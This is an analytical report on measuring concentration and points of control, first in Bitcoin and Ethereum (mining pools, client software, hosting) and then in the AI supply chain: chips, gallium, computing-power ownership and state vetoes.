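Dropping or delaying messages can reduce the mining power needed for an attack. When news of a block arrives late, miners waste effort extending an out-of-date chain, so an attacker needs less than half the total mining power to outpace them. Sultanik and colleagues calculated that ordinary delays in early 2021 had already lowered the threshold to about 49%. A delay of a few minutes would lower it to 40%, and one of just under an hour to as little as 20%. A company able to delay messages could therefore lower the threshold without owning any mining machines.

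The investment firm CoinShares replied in *Bitcoin is Decentralised* (July 2022) that such isolation is impractical, because an attacker would have to control every connection of the target, and a node's operator can choose trusted computers to connect to. This is a fair objection to treating the lower thresholds as likely. Sultanik and colleagues calculated the effect of a delay but did not establish whether anyone could delay the main pools for an hour.

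Ethereum has roughly 894,000 validators, but many can run on one machine, so that count can overstate how dispersed the network is. Neumueller's *Ethereum After the Merge*, a 2026 report from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, traced about 8,522 nodes to estimate their electricity use. It found that 36% were in homes and the rest were in data centres. Three companies, Hetzner, Amazon Web Services and OVH, hosted about 40% of all nodes, or more than 60% of those in data centres.

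A share of that size matters because a block becomes final only when validators holding two thirds of the stake vote for it, so losing more than a third at once halts finality. New blocks may still appear, but users can no longer be sure that recent payments won't be reversed. If validators were spread evenly over the nodes, an outage at all three hosts would be enough to halt finality.

Validators may not be spread evenly across Ethereum nodes. *Cambridge research puts 31% of Ethereum node activity in the US* (2026), an article in The Block, reported Neumueller's caution that nobody knows how many validators run behind any given node. *Is Ethereum really a world computer*, by Four Pillars, counted validators instead and put the US share at 38%. Only the validator count places the country above the one-third threshold, since its share of nodes is 31%.

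Neumueller personally considered the distribution healthy. That is reasonable if the danger is an accident, since three separate companies rarely fail on the same day, but less reassuring if it is a legal order, because about 39% of the nodes were in the European Union, where Hetzner and OVH have their headquarters. A company's own rules can have a similar effect. Hetzner's terms of service at one point barred customers from running blockchain nodes.

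### One program, one failure

Shared software creates the same kind of dependence as a shared host. Each Ethereum node needs an execution client, which processes transactions, and a consensus client, which handles voting on blocks. In 2016, attackers made Geth, the main execution client, perform a slow disk operation tens of thousands of times per block. According to *Client diversity*, Ethereum kept working because some nodes ran other clients that did not share the weakness.

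Geth's dominance later grew, partly because it lost a rival. According to an account quoted in Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug*, Geth and a client called Parity once had roughly equal use, but Parity's founder stopped developing it after someone exploited a flaw in the company's wallet software. By early 2024, 84% of validators used Geth, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. The Nethermind bug took about 8% of validators offline, and developers fixed it within four hours. A similar bug in Geth could have stopped Ethereum from finalising blocks.

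By October 2025, *Client diversity* put Geth at 41% and another execution client, Nethermind, at 38%, although an outdated paragraph on the same page still gives Geth about 85%. Neumueller's 2026 count of nodes also found about 79% running one or the other. Neither program now has the two-thirds share that could finalise an invalid chain, which was the worst danger. But both have more than a third, so a serious bug in either could halt finality. In early 2024, only Geth had a share that large.

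Geth's 41% is also partly an assumption. *Data Methodology*, a page on clientdiversity.org, explains that operators had reported their software for 59.4% of the network. The compilers assumed that 40% of the remainder used Geth, 40% used Nethermind and the rest used smaller clients. If the October figure relied on those proportions, about 16 of Geth's 41 points came from the assumption. Geth's true share could then have been from 25%, if no non-reporting validators used it, to 65%, if all of them did.

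A failure can test such estimates. Early on 4 December 2025, nearly all nodes running Prysm, a consensus client, began to exhaust their computing resources. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* explains that the nodes had received votes from computers that were out of step with the network, and rebuilt old states of the ledger to check them, sometimes hundreds of times at once. The faulty code had run on test networks for a month without trouble. Over about four and a half hours, Ethereum missed 248 of 1,344 chances to add a block, and validators lost about 382 ether, Ethereum's currency, in voting rewards.

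Participation in the voting fell from about 97% to between 75% and 77%, depending on the source. Ethereum developers noted in their *Post Fusaka issues summary* that the drop roughly matched Prysm's share of nodes. Estimates of that share had varied widely. The October 2025 figure of 31% came from software that guesses which client produced a block from the block's style. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) used requests sent to the Flashbots relay, a service that passes blocks to validators, and found that in the week after the failure, proposers that used only Prysm accounted for 15% of block slots, and those that used it at all for up to 38%. The observed drop of 20 to 22 points falls within the range of these estimates. It measures how many votes disappear when Prysm fails, which the earlier estimates were meant to predict.

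Finality survived because more than two thirds of validators were still voting, which the Prysm team credited to the variety of clients.

In an earlier incident, on 11 and 12 May 2023, Ethereum stopped finalising blocks for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour, even though it had several clients. At the worst point only 31% of validators took part. Prysm alone could not explain the drop, because it had just 33% of the network. Prysm and Teku, clients from different teams, both used up their resources rebuilding old states. Lighthouse, a third client, discarded the votes causing the problem and kept running. Counting clients therefore overstated how many independent ways Ethereum had of handling the problem. The network recovered both times without anyone intervening, and the effect on users was small.

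Concern has since shifted to Lighthouse. After the December failure, the Prysm team warned that Lighthouse might have more than 56% of the network, a figure from a survey that counts each node once, however many validators it runs. Data Always found that 39% of block slots came from proposers using only Lighthouse, or 45% after leaving out slots not visible to the relay. Including every setup that might use Lighthouse raised the share to 69%. Although this is above the dangerous two thirds, some of these validators compare several clients before voting, so a bug in Lighthouse would not necessarily make them vote wrongly.

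### Can miners simply leave?

CoinShares' main reply to Sultanik and colleagues was that a pool's share greatly overstates its power. Miners own their machines and can switch them to another pool with a few keystrokes. A pool that used its members' machines to attack Bitcoin would lose those members, and might also reduce the value of the coins that it and the miners earn.

Pools do lose their customers. *An empirical analysis of pool hopping behavior in the Bitcoin blockchain* (Tovanich, Soulié and colleagues, 2021) lists 35 pools that had each mined more than 1,000 blocks, 23 of which had stopped by September 2020. Coin Metrics' *Granular mining pool mapping with Bitcoin's coinbase outputs* treats this turnover as a sign of competition, but warns that common ownership complicates that interpretation. Shares still move quickly. According to Hashrate Index, Foundry fell from 31.6% to 26.6%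 of blocks between mid-May and early October 2026, while F2Pool rose from 11.4% to 16.4%. Each figure covers about 1,000 blocks, so luck alone could shift Foundry's share by a percentage point or two, but probably not by five. Some of the change may also come from miners buying machines or switching them off.

Tovanich and colleagues then asked why miners move. They followed each pool's rewards through the ledger to the addresses it paid, compared the lists of payees from month to month, and found that pool fees and the method of sharing rewards influenced miners' choices. In a later article, *The evolution of mining pools and miners' behaviors in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2022), they found that pools' terms had converged and mining had become more stable. These findings are good evidence that miners leave an expensive pool, but weak evidence that they would leave one that censored other people's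 transactions while paying its members as well as its rivals did. The measurements are also imperfect. Cortesi, Bruschi and colleagues, in *A New Approach For Bitcoin Pool-Hopping Detection*, considered pool-hopping poorly understood because there was no precise way to detect it.

*A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* (2019) found that in each of the three largest pools, fewer than 18 members received over half of the payouts that the researchers could identify. If so few miners supply half of a pool's computing power, they could shrink it within minutes by leaving together, but an attacker who wanted them to stay would also have few people to persuade.

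Miners must first notice that something is wrong. A job shows which earlier block it builds on, so a careful miner could detect an attempt to extend a secret chain. The fingerprints do not show which transactions the pool left out. Outsiders can look for missing transactions afterwards, as 0xB10C did in January 2025 for fifteen from addresses under US sanctions. F2Pool might have been filtering them, but other pools included them in the blocks that followed. As long as the rest of the network accepts a transaction, one pool can only delay it.

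A miner who switches pools may still get the same template. Moving from Poolin to BTC.com in the summer of 2024 would have changed the name on the miner's blocks but almost nothing about their contents. Brooks (2026), in *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns*, reported in October that Binance would close its pool in November and that its miners would probably go to larger ones. If they go to AntPool, concentration by tag will rise, but control over the contents of blocks will hardly change if Binance Pool was still using AntPool's templates. If they go to Foundry, AntPool's group will shrink.

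Miners would be more independent if they built their own templates. Ocean offers software for this, and Kumar reports that a miner first used another system, Stratum V2 job declaration, to produce a Bitcoin block in June 2026. Ocean had at most about 2% of blocks in Hashrate Index's May figures.

The defence works best against slow abuses such as high fees, because miners have time to compare pools. It is weaker against an attack that succeeds within an hour, before enough miners react. Users of client software have been less inclined to leave after a failure. Data Always saw no meaningful rise in Lighthouse use in the two weeks after Prysm's outage, and most Prysm users had been able to fix the problem by changing one setting.

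### Lessons for measuring other systems

How to group parties depends on what the analyst is worried they might do. Another Bitcoin researcher, mononautical, found a single transaction that spent mining rewards from AntPool, Braiins, Binance Pool, SecPool and F2Pool. This suggests that F2Pool belongs with the others, but 0xB10C found that F2Pool's block templates resembled none of theirs, and F2Pool is known to build its own. An analyst worried about censorship should therefore count F2Pool separately, while one worried about pressure on whoever handles the rewards might group it with AntPool.

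Grouping can also overstate concentration. If a mining pool's members build their own block templates, each member decides what goes into their blocks, so counting the pool as a single party exaggerates its control over transactions. Analysts therefore need evidence whether they are splitting one name into several parties or merging several names into one.

When ownership records are missing, behaviour is useful evidence if there is a baseline to compare it with. AntPool and Poolin's 99% is striking because two apparently independent pools scored 1%. Shared errors are stronger evidence than shared good choices, which competitors can reach separately. The same reasoning applies to AI products that may share an underlying model.

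Developers of software that everyone runs have less control when users decide whether to update. Kumar found that the Lightning changes took between 8 and 20 months to reach half of Bitcoin's mining power after Bitcoin Core released them. When a change paid well and needed only a new setting, miners adopted it before Bitcoin Core did. Miners with half the mining power accepted cheaper transactions 43 days before Bitcoin Core made them standard. A company that runs its software on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, so it has more control than Bitcoin Core's developers would with the same market share.

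## How can the blockchain method be applied to AI?

A 2022 survey by Ovezik and colleagues sets out a procedure for finding points of control in a blockchain. The survey divides a blockchain into eight layers. For each layer, the analyst identifies a resource, the parties who control it directly or indirectly, and the properties of the ledger that would be at risk if too few parties controlled it.

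There are four such properties. Safety means that all honest users see the same settled transactions, and liveness means that new transactions keep being added to the ledger. Privacy means that outsiders cannot easily connect a user's transactions to the user or to one another. Stability means that the coin's supply and price are reasonably predictable. Most layers put several of these at risk, and the table gives one example for each.

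| Layer | Resource | Relevant parties | Example of a property at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Mining power or stake | Machine makers, cloud providers | Liveness: a defect in one maker's machines slows the network |
| Software | Computers on the network, coins in wallets | Client and wallet programs, and their developers | Safety: a bug makes computers accept invalid transactions |
| Network | Links between clusters of computers, and the computers that newcomers contact first | Operators of those computers | Safety: a computer that loses touch with the rest follows a false chain |
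| Consensus | Mining power or stake, owned or delegated | Miners, coin holders, pool leaders | Safety: a majority reverses payments |
| Coin economics | Coins, and the money available to trade them | Holders, custodians, exchanges | Stability: a large holder moves the price |
| Ledger access services | Coins in wallets that don't check the ledger themselves | Operators of the computers those wallets rely on | Safety: an operator reports a payment that never happened |
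| Governance | Decision-making power, development funds | Everyone active in the system | Stability: a dispute splits the system in two |
| Geography | All of the above | Regions and legal jurisdictions | Liveness: a ban removes much of the mining power |

The same resource can appear in several layers, with different parties in each. For example, coin holders own stake, but the validators it backs often run on a cloud company's machines. Counting only owners would not have shown that in August 2022 a single company hosted 731 of the 1,254 validators on the Avalanche blockchain, with about 72% of the stake.

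### The Minimum Decentralization Test

Ovezik and colleagues also propose a pass-or-fail test, the Minimum Decentralization Test. A blockchain fails if, in any layer, one legal person (an individual or an organisation, such as a company or foundation) controls enough of the relevant parties to violate a property.

Stablecoins that hold ordinary money in reserve, such as Tether and USDC, fail the test. The issuer keeps dollars in a bank account and promises to exchange each token for one. The tokens may move on a blockchain with thousands of independent validators, but one company issues and redeems them. If it stops redeeming them, no validator can pay the holders instead. Ovezik and colleagues classify this control under the governance layer. Wrapped Bitcoin failed for the same reason, since one custodian, BitGo, created all the tokens that stood in for bitcoins on another blockchain.

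Counting legal persons can change whether a system passes the test. Srinivasan and Lee gave Bitcoin the lowest possible score because most of its computers ran the same program, Bitcoin Core. Many independent developers write that program, so its dominance alone would not make Bitcoin fail a test that counts legal persons. They are less likely to collude than one company's staff, but a bug in Bitcoin Core would do the same damage whoever wrote it.

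Most individual AI products would fail the test. The company behind a chatbot, for example, can change it or switch it off. The test is more informative about frontier AI as a whole, where the question is whether one legal person could stop everyone else from building or using it. ASML seems to have that power over new leading-edge chips. A pass would not be very reassuring, though, because a layer passes whether it would take two companies to cause the harm or two hundred.

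### A matching table for AI

Ovezik and colleagues developed their method for blockchains, and the version below adapts it to AI. AI has no ledger to protect, so four harmful actions replace the four properties: halting supply, denying access, altering what a model does for its users, and keeping a stronger model to oneself.

| Layer | Resource | Relevant parties | What a large enough coalition could do |
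|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New AI chips per year | Chip designers, factories, makers of memory and machines | Halt supply, so that developers keep the chips they have but cannot add more |
| Computing power | Installed AI chips and the electricity to run them | Cloud companies, developers with their own data centres | Deny access, so that a developer cannot train or run a model |
| Data | Text, recordings, expert answers, user conversations | Publishers, websites, data-labelling companies, developers | Deny access to new material, or alter a model by tampering with what it learns from |
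| Weights | Copies of the most capable models | Developers, and anyone with a copy of open weights | Keep a stronger model to itself, or alter a model by retraining it |
| Deployment | Requests answered | Model providers, cloud companies, app makers | Deny access, or alter answers with hidden instructions and filters |
| Decision rights | Authority to approve, stop or redirect the work | Executives, boards, investors, governments | Order any of the above |

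Szeląg and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, found no accepted definition of decentralisation that covers all computer communication systems. They proposed one and applied it to both blockchains and federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without pooling their data. Even with a common definition, analysts who move a measure from one kind of system to another need to disclose how they drew each network and what they treated as its centre, so that the results can be compared.

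Decision rights need their own row because an actor can hold a resource without being free to use it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates technical control from institutional control. Technical control is the actual ability to monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should be done. The paper treats a power to stop a system as a claim rather than a fact until someone has used or tested it, which is a sensible standard for filling in the row.

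Percentages are more meaningful in some rows than in others. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and that one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep others from using them. If a company has 60% of the chips, only 40% are left for its rivals, but they may still have full copies of any dataset it uses.

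### When every layer is needed

Akimitsu treats the AI stack as a chain of production. If every link is necessary, a coalition can stop production by breaking just one. Srinivasan and Lee scored a blockchain by its weakest part for the same reason. They also allowed the parts to have different thresholds, and suggested that an attacker might need 75% of the exchanges but only 51% of the miners.

Extending this to AI requires a threshold for each layer, which we can derive from how much the other suppliers could produce. Suppose AI development continues as long as every layer supplies at least a fraction *d* of its normal output. A coalition with a share *s* of one layer stops supplying, and the remaining suppliers raise their output by a fraction *g*. The layer now supplies (1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) of its normal output, which is less than *d* when

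*s* > 1 − *d* / (1 + *g*)

The right-hand side is the τ to use in that layer's threshold index.

Suppose an industry has three layers, *d* is one half, and nobody has spare capacity. Then τ is 50% in every layer.

| Layer | Shares | HHI | Parties needed to halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 70%, 30% | 5,800 | 1 |
| Computing power | 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 2,250 | 2 |
| Models | Ten developers with 10% each | 1,000 | 6 |

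A single party can halt this industry, because the larger chip company can. In general, if *k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₘ are the threshold indices of *m* layers,

parties needed to halt the system = the smallest of *k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₘ

A smaller coalition would not be enough, because every layer would still have the output it needs. The three indices average 3, but that is not the number of parties needed to halt anything.

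Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each AI company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. This is true of the ten developers in the example, since the other nine carry on if one stops. The larger chip company could slow all ten, because they all depend on it.

Spare capacity can change how many parties it takes to halt the industry, even when their shares stay the same. If the smaller chip company could double its output, *g* would be 1 in that layer and τ would rise to 75%. The larger company could then no longer halt the industry alone, so the number of parties needed would rise from one to two. With open weights, *g* is practically unlimited, because anyone who still has a copy can make more. The threshold is then close to 100%, so withdrawing the model would require everyone who holds it to agree.

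The time allowed for replacement matters in the same way. A miner can change pools in minutes, but replacing a chip factory takes years, and Akimitsu reports that a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a connection to the grid. In these layers *g* may be close to zero for the first months and large a few years later. The index is still valid when replacement is slow, but the analyst has to say how long the halt would last. A year without new chips, for example, would leave existing models running.

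Building frontier AI is harder than halting it, because the builder needs access at every layer. In the example, no company can build alone. The larger chip company can stop everyone else but has no computing power or model of its own, and the largest computing company cannot expand if both chip companies refuse to supply it.

If the larger chip company, the largest computing company and one developer merged, the shares within each layer would stay the same, and so would the three HHIs and the number of parties needed to halt the industry. Yet the merged company could build models without anyone's permission and refuse chips to its rivals. An analyst who measures each layer separately would miss this change, although it gives the company the opportunity it would need to keep the strongest models to itself.

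Such a position could also be hard to reverse. Ovezik and colleagues describe a similar problem in blockchains where influence depends on stake. An attacker with a majority of the stake can stay in control indefinitely by blocking transactions that would transfer stake to others. If influence depends on computing power instead, honest miners can add machines until they outgrow an attacker. A chip company that refuses to supply its challengers is more like the attacker with a majority of the stake.

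The smallest-layer rule addresses the risk of a system being halted, and it does not suit every other risk. Ju and colleagues note that dispersion among blockchain applications encourages competition more than it provides security. In AI, a developer can alter its own model without a coalition. The risk then depends on how many people use the model and how easily they could switch to another.

Some risks grow with the number of parties. Ovezik and colleagues observe that if a system cannot tolerate even one corrupt participant, every extra participant gives an attacker another target. The theft of dangerous model weights is one such risk. If each developer had an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 2% with one developer and about 18% with ten.

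### Gaps that make the count less certain

AI has no public ledger, so analysts have to estimate shares from company statements, customs data and market research. This makes an index less certain but not meaningless, if the analyst shows how reliable each figure is. Akimitsu sorts figures into four tiers: "measured" (a count or an official statistic), "derived" (calculated from measured parts), "modeled" (an estimate with stated assumptions) and "proxy" (a stand-in for something else, such as cloud revenue for installed computing power).

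The analyst can then carry the uncertainty in the shares through to the index. In the invented industry, the two largest computing companies have 55% between them, so two parties can halt that layer and its index is 2. If each company's share might be three points too high, the true total could be as low as 49% and the index could be 3, so the analyst should report "2 or 3".

It is harder to know what is missing altogether. Cen and colleagues built their network starting from 36 model providers and found that the network's model layer was about as concentrated as it would be with 28 organisations of equal size. They take a number below 36 as a sign that their coverage is fairly good. This is weak evidence, because a search that starts from 36 providers will find many links to those providers however much it misses elsewhere.

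Unlike bitcoins, chips also differ in speed. Suppose one company has 100 old chips and another has 50 new ones, each four times as fast. The first has 67% of the chips, but the second has 67% of the computing power. Measuring calculations per second instead of counting chips removes most of the problem. Some error remains because a chip's useful speed also depends on its memory, its connections to other chips and the task.

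### Differences that make a majority meaningless

A blockchain's program sets the share of validators needed to control it. In March 2022, hackers took control of a majority of the validators of Ronin, a blockchain used mainly for games, and stole more than $625 million. AI has no such threshold, so a company that answered 51% of the world's AI requests would gain no power over the other 49%. Anyone can calculate a Nakamoto coefficient from usage shares, but it only gives the number of parties needed to reach a majority of usage, which doesn't show how many could control AI.

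The remedy is to start with an action and work out what share of the resource it requires, as in the derivation above. Where a real voting rule exists, as on a company's board, that rule sets the threshold. If no share would make the action possible, no index can be calculated.

A second such problem is that models have no common unit. Ovezik and colleagues restrict their 2025 framework to resources with interchangeable units, such as coins and computing power. Suppose there are 100 models, and one company has the only one that can break into well-defended computer networks. That company has 1% of the models but all of that capability, so the number of parties with a majority of the models doesn't show who could carry out such an attack. Analysts should choose the capability first and then count the parties that have a model with it.

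A second count is needed because states have power over firms. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

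*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The order applied to one company's models, so it did not halt the industry, but that company's market share would not have shown that a government could switch off its models.

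Analysts can allow for this by calculating each index twice, first with firms as the parties and then with states. If six of the ten developers in the invented industry were in one country, halting the model layer would take six firms but only one government. China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining shows why the second count matters. The country had hosted as much as 71% of the network's mining power, and Ovezik and colleagues report that total power fell by about two thirds in a month. Bitcoin's rules make the puzzles easier after miners leave, which brings the pace of new blocks back to normal, but AI has no such automatic adjustment.

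Even counting by state fails when several governments each have a veto. A chip might depend on an American design, a Taiwanese factory and a Dutch machine, and any of the three governments could stop its production. Assigning the chip to one country leaves out two of the vetoes, and assigning it to all three makes the shares add up to 300%, so a Nakamoto coefficient calculated either way is meaningless. A better method is to list the smallest groups of governments that could stop production. In this example, each of the three governments is such a group by itself.

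A new law can create a veto over AI without changing who holds the chips. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 to give the government the power to shut down AI models. If it passed, the parties in the decision-rights row would have new powers, but the shares in the other five rows would stay the same.

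## How concentrated are AI chips and computing power?

The HHI for AI chips and computing power can range from about 300 to 10,000, depending on which product an analyst counts and which party they attribute it to.

### From cloud services to raw materials

Akimitsu measured the whole supply chain on one scale, mostly using market figures for 2025. The table below shows six of the steps. Engineers use chip-design software to lay out a processor, and advanced packaging joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. The last column is a rough test of how replaceable the leaders are. If the parties in the second column stopped supplying, all the others would have to produce this multiple of their normal output to maintain half the usual supply.

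| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI | Output needed from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Three companies, 63% | 1,410 | 1.4 times normal |
| Chip-design software | Three companies, 74% | 2,030 | 1.9 times |
| High-bandwidth memory | One company, 57% | 4,174 | 1.2 times |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 5 times |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | No others exist |
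| Gallium | China, 99% | 9,804 | 50 times |

Concentration generally rises toward the raw inputs. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated end of the supply chain. Regulators can use merger law at that end, but no American agency can order a second company to build ASML's scanners or make a foreign state share its refining capacity. Governments therefore compete over the upstream layers with export controls and subsidies.

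Concentration rises less steadily up the supply chain than it appears to in the six rows. Copper mining, which is further upstream than any chip factory, has an index of only 1,206. No supplier dominates electricity, yet about 2,600 gigawatts of proposed American generating capacity is waiting for a grid connection. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and may use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. A developer can therefore run short of power even if no one is withholding it.

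Part of the slope also comes from a change of unit. Akimitsu's chip figures are by company, while the mineral figures are by country, and grouping companies by country can only raise an HHI or leave it unchanged. High-bandwidth memory has three makers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If the leader, SK Hynix, has 57% of the market, an index of 4,174 implies about 22% and 21% for the other two. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so the index by country is around 6,600. Conversely, counting China's several gallium producers separately would lower the gallium figure, but foreign buyers would still depend on one government, which licenses all of those producers' exports.

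Akimitsu squares each named share but leaves the unnamed remainder out of the sum, as if it belonged to countless tiny suppliers. The published figures are therefore minimums. This omission hardly matters for packaging, where a single rival with the remaining 10% would add only 100 points to TSMC's 8,100. It matters more for cloud services, where the three leaders leave 37% to other companies. Four companies with equal parts of that share would add about 340 points, which could raise the index to around 1,750, just short of the 1,800 threshold in the US merger guidelines.

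### How solid are the figures?

The gallium figure has the best evidence. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, estimates that China produced 900,000 kilograms of new gallium in 2025, Russia 6,000 and Japan 3,000. Akimitsu found that the squares of their percentage shares add up to 9,804. Using Schnebele's rounded world total of 900,000 kilograms would have put China's share at exactly 100% and the three countries' combined share above 100%. Akimitsu avoids this by using the sum of the listed countries whenever it exceeds the published total.

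The other figures come largely from market-research firms. Akimitsu rates the revenue-based cloud figure as only a "proxy", and several of the chip figures are unaudited trade estimates.

These figures depend on how the market is defined. The packaging figure covers only CoWoS, TSMC's own method, so a chip designer who could use another company's method would face a less concentrated market. Akimitsu also reports that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors that run AI models, but that cannot be its share of all AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own processors, TPUs, made up almost 4 million of the roughly 20 million units of computing power that chipmakers had delivered by the end of 2025. Google had been using its TPUs itself or renting them out, so a count of chips for sale could easily miss them.

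### Gallium as a test case

Akimitsu's reason for fearing lost supply more than higher prices is a standard result about costs. Let *p* be the input's price, *x* the amount that goes into one unit of the product, and *C* the cost of making that unit. The input's share of the cost is

θ = *px* / *C*

and a 1% rise in *p* raises *C* by θ%. If the maker cannot use less of the input, multiplying its price by *k* raises the product's cost by θ(*k* − 1). With θ at a thousandth, even a tenfold price adds only 0.9%.

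American users spend little on gallium, according to Schnebele's figures. They reported consuming 19,000 kilograms in 2025, which would have cost about $11 million at that year's average import price. At ten times that price, the same amount would still have cost only about $110 million.

China's ban on gallium sales to the United States, which began in December 2024, offers evidence of how losing that supply affects American users. Despite the ban, US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms. Reported consumption and users' stocks barely changed, though the average import price rose by about a third, from $439 to $580 per kilogram. The clearest sign of disruption was a fall of about a quarter in imports of gallium arsenide wafers, a processed form of the metal.

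The effect was much less severe than the index of 9,804 would suggest, because the index covers only newly produced gallium and American buyers could also get recycled gallium. AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that the United States turned to Canada and Japan, which mostly sell gallium recovered from scrap. China had supplied only 18% of US gallium metal imports between 2021 and 2024, less than either country. However, recycling cannot grow for long without new metal to recycle.

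By September 2026, gallium and germanium cost nine to ten times as much outside China as when China's export controls began in 2023, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国* (2026). China's gallium exports to countries other than the United States fell from more than 15 tonnes in October 2025 to three kilograms in April 2026. Japan, one of America's alternative suppliers, received no Chinese gallium for four months, according to Nurmamat's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (2026).

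China suspended its ban on gallium sales to the United States in November 2025 for a year and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to the US military still applies, according to Global Times's *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Exporters also still need licences, and Chinese customs data show no gallium metal going to the United States since June 2023. In December 2026, AsiaOne reported that China had approved a first shipment, of less than a tonne. That would last American users under three weeks. A database of export bans would record a year of open trade, so an indicator of who can exclude whom should use shipment data as well as laws.

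Other gallium producers could not replace China quickly. Schnebele lists about 120 tonnes of annual capacity outside China, including plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan that stopped production a decade or more ago. At full output, this capacity would equal 13% of world production in 2025. 观察者网 cites an S&P Global forecast that non-Chinese plants will be able to supply only about 20 tonnes a year by the end of 2026, 678 tonnes less than demand outside China. If eight announced projects succeed, those plants would be able to supply 386 tonnes in 2030, but buyers outside China would still need China for about 65% of their gallium.

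Gallium is available outside China because it occurs in bauxite, the main aluminium ore, wherever bauxite is found. Akimitsu notes that Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product between bauxite and aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. China also dominates the processing of other minerals. It has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the world's graphite, and it has 1.3% of the cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the cobalt. This concentration is less permanent than a monopoly on ore would be, because factories can be built elsewhere, but an established producer can cut its price until newcomers fail. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production when cheaper Chinese gallium arrived.

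Gallium may also matter less to AI than its index suggests. The processors that train models are made of silicon, and the gallium uses Schnebele lists are in other components, such as laser diodes and the circuits in telecommunications equipment and high-performance computers. Some of these uses have substitutes, such as indium phosphide for gallium arsenide in certain infrared lasers, but no substitute works as well in many military devices. An AI data centre without gallium parts would need redesigned optical links and power supplies, whereas nobody could make more of the most advanced processors without ASML's scanners.

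### Who owns the computing power?

The companies that hold chips today decide what runs on them, but no public register lists how many each company has. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold from the manufacturer's revenue and typical prices, then divides them among the buyers.

Each company's share of the chips has to be estimated, because Nvidia says that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the institute starts with financial analysts' estimates, then checks them against what the customers report spending on buildings and equipment. When Meta's overall spending rose rapidly in 2025, for example, Epoch raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from 11% to 13%. Microsoft was the largest buyer, at 21%.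 Epoch also adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and converts everything to the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 processors, based on how many simple calculations a chip can do per second. Akimitsu would class the results as "modeled".

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Google owned about 5 million, a quarter of the total, and Meta about 2.3 million. Epoch AI estimates that those two companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American owners.

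After Google's 25% and Meta's 11.5%, about 34.5% remains for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The HHI would range from about 1,150, if those three had equal shares, to about 1,470, if one of them nearly matched Google and another held the rest. Both figures leave out smaller owners, as Akimitsu's method does. It takes three or four owners to reach a majority.

Akimitsu's index of 1,410 for cloud services falls within this range, but only by coincidence, because it is based on revenue rather than computing power. Meta owns more than a tenth of the world's AI computing power but has no cloud division, so it has no cloud revenue. Google's cloud business uses about half of the company's computing power, and its own laboratory, search engine and advertising use the rest. Cloud revenue also includes income from storing files and hosting websites. It rises with prices even when no chips are added,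 as it did in early 2026, when renting a chip for an hour became about 30% more expensive.

A better test than whether a few owners hold a majority of computing power is whether they could deny it to a developer, since no rule gives a majority special authority. If the five largest American owners all refused to serve OpenAI, other owners outside China would still have the equivalent of almost 5 million H100s, nearly three times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But the rising rental price suggests that most of those chips would already be in use. A developer that lost its suppliers would have to outbid other customers and wait for contracts to expire, so even a smaller group of owners could delay it badly.

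### Owner, tenant or state?

Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts the same chips by user and gives these estimates for December 2025, each with the range in which the true figure probably lies.

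| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
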